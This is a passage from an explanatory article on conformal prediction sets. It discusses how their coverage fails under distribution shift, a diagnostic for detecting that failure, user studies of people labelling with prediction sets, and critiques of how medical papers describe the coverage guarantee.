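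Lee proposes a diagnostic that a user can compute before the shift. It uses SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. The diagnostic is the top input's share of the total contribution, averaged over many predictions. A classifier that depends heavily on one input can fail badly when that input takes unfamiliar values. Lee treats a share above 40% as a warning, unless another important input has stayed stable, as one had for the sales office.

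The rank correlation between this share and the loss of coverage was 0.83, but with only eight tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 1.00. Tasks with more classes also lost more coverage. After Lee adjusted for the number of classes, the correlation fell to 0.63 and was no longer statistically significant. The 40% limit comes from the same eight tasks.

He then added eight datasets from other fields, and the correlation across all 16 tasks was 0.85. Four of the new datasets had no real shift, so their coverage would probably have held whatever the diagnostic predicted, which makes the correlation less reassuring. Only two of the eight lost more than 15 points of coverage on average, and the diagnostic flagged one and missed the other. It also worked poorly for random forests and neural networks, so it offers little help with image or text classifiers.

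In the three worst tasks, the classifiers became more confident as coverage collapsed, which would have misled anyone monitoring only the classifiers' uncertainty. A few labels would have revealed the failure. With coverage at 14%, the betting test above raises an alarm after about six orders on average.

Repairing the prediction sets was harder than detecting the problem. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès raised coverage for the sales group by 72 percentage points, but the sets then contained at least 74% of the 459 groups. On the same task, RAPS reduced the coverage loss from 74 percentage points to 10, and its sets contained 232 groups on average. For shipping conditions, RAPS made the coverage loss slightly worse.

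### People labelling damaged photographs

A prediction set that contains the true label helps people only if they can find the label in it. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online to label 16 ImageNet photographs each, 12 of which had severe blur, snow or frost added. Participants could choose any of the 1,000 labels and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. They were randomly assigned to see no predictions, the classifier's best guess, its ten best guesses, or a RAPS prediction set with a 95% coverage target. The classifier's probabilities were shown with the guesses but not with the sets.

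Overall, people were right 41% of the time without predictions, 63% with the best guess, 64% with ten guesses and 66% with prediction sets. The last three averages are close, but the results vary more between types of image. In the table, "easy" images are those on which the classifier gave the true label a high probability, and a dash means the paper shows the result only in a plot.

| Images | Average set size | No predictions | Best guess | Ten guesses | Prediction set |
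|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, easy | 5 or 28 | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Damaged, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Damaged, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| Undamaged, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 56% | 65% | 74% |

On easy damaged images, the model's top guess was always right, so a longer list could only distract people. On hard ones, the top guess was right at most 10% of the time, and prediction sets gave people a much better chance of finding the answer. But for the images with the largest sets, people did just as well with no predictions. A user doesn't know in advance which images are easy, because that depends on the true label.

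Participants given prediction sets labeled 74% of hard undamaged images correctly when the sets were small, but only 53% when the sets averaged 52 labels. Larger sets take longer to search, but the images that produce them are also harder, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. When participants with prediction sets mislabeled an undamaged image, the set contained the true label 60% of the time.

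The experiment did not test what happens when coverage fails. RAPS made the sets much larger for damaged images, so they contained the true label at least 90% of the time in every group. Zhang and colleagues leave reduced coverage to future work. Their data suggest that it could be a serious problem, since 48% of the participants with prediction sets chose all their answers for damaged images from the sets. Only 3% of those who saw a single guess gave that guess every time.

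### Smaller sets and expert users

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found a more consistent benefit in a randomized trial without distribution shift. Their 450 participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. A third saw no predictions, a third saw the classifier's three best guesses, and a third saw RAPS sets calibrated to match the coverage of the three guesses. The RAPS sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels.

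On all three tasks, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with three guesses, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The advantage was largest when the set contained a single label. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

The researchers also tested set size by giving a new group larger sets for the emotion task, with the same classifier and coverage target. When the average set size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. This is a better test of set size than comparing different images, but the difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

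People can do better with prediction sets than without them and still do worse than the classifier alone. On the emotion task, the classifier's first guess was right 67% of the time, and people with sets would have done better to accept it every time. The classifier alone also did better on the names task. On photographs, people with sets did better than the classifier overall, but they tended to do worse than people working alone when the classifier recognized an object poorly.

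Participants chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage suggested they should, 92% of the time on the emotion task. This works only if the stated coverage is accurate. If coverage fell to 70% on comments from another site and people still chose from the set 92% of the time, they could be right at most 78% of the time.

Evidence from doctors is limited. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) showed 62 cardiologists ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with either one suggested diagnosis or a set of them. Sets improved accuracy, especially in complex cases (d = 0.53) and for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67). This was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which people behind the scenes stand in for a working system. The results support showing doctors several options, but the study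 did not test whether a real classifier would supply the right ones at a new hospital.

Prediction sets can differ considerably from the lists of possible diagnoses that doctors use, although supporters often compare the two. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets exactly matched the labels that experts had given to an image only about a third of the time.

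### How medical papers describe the guarantee

In the emotion task of Cresswell and colleagues, the screen displayed "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels in the set. But the marginal guarantee holds only on average over all comments, not for the particular comment on the screen.

Jessica Hullman, one of Zhang's co-authors, criticizes medical papers for this kind of claim in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. Her first example is a *Nature Medicine* commentary, apparently *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues. That commentary calls for "personalised measures of uncertainty" from techniques such as conformal prediction. Hullman agrees that doctors need to know when to distrust a prediction, but objects that no method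 can guarantee coverage for each patient without further assumptions.

She also objects to papers that suggest conformal prediction can handle a shift without any knowledge of it. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) makes a related mistake when it states that exchangeability "permits certain forms of distributional shift". Exchangeability rules out any shift between calibration and use.

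Other claims are accurate but easy to overrate. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, reports that the sets contained the right label for 79.7% of the samples that the classifier got wrong, and describes the sets as "concrete clinical prompts for individual patients". Much of that 79.7% follows from the coverage target. For example, if a classifier is 60% accurate and its sets always contain its first guess, 92% coverage requires the sets to contain the right label for 80% of its mistakes. A doctor still has to work out which label in the set is right.

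Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*, point out that a model can be accurate on average and still be highly uncertain about particular people or groups. A prediction set depends on the patient's own scan, so one reader of Hullman's post suggests that it can express uncertainty about a case without quantifying it. Hullman accepts this reading as long as nobody mistakes the coverage rate for the probability that this patient's set contains the correct label.

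She also defends conformal prediction against critics who dismiss it for what its simplest version lacks. Some versions guarantee coverage for each class or for chosen groups of patients, and others allow for specified shifts. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), which addresses small samples, similarly concludes that the method remains valuable with a large calibration set and a guarantee for the hospital's particular set, such as a PAC guarantee.

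Even when a prediction set is described accurately, it may be unclear what a doctor should do with it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the optimal use of these sets "underdefined". A set containing "benign mole" and "melanoma" doesn't show whether the risk of melanoma is 2% or 45%, and the decision to operate may depend on that risk. The insurance analyst raises the same problem for patients. A hospital might order biopsies at a predicted risk of 1% to find nearly every case of a disease, but that doesn't mean the invasive test makes sense for a particular patient.
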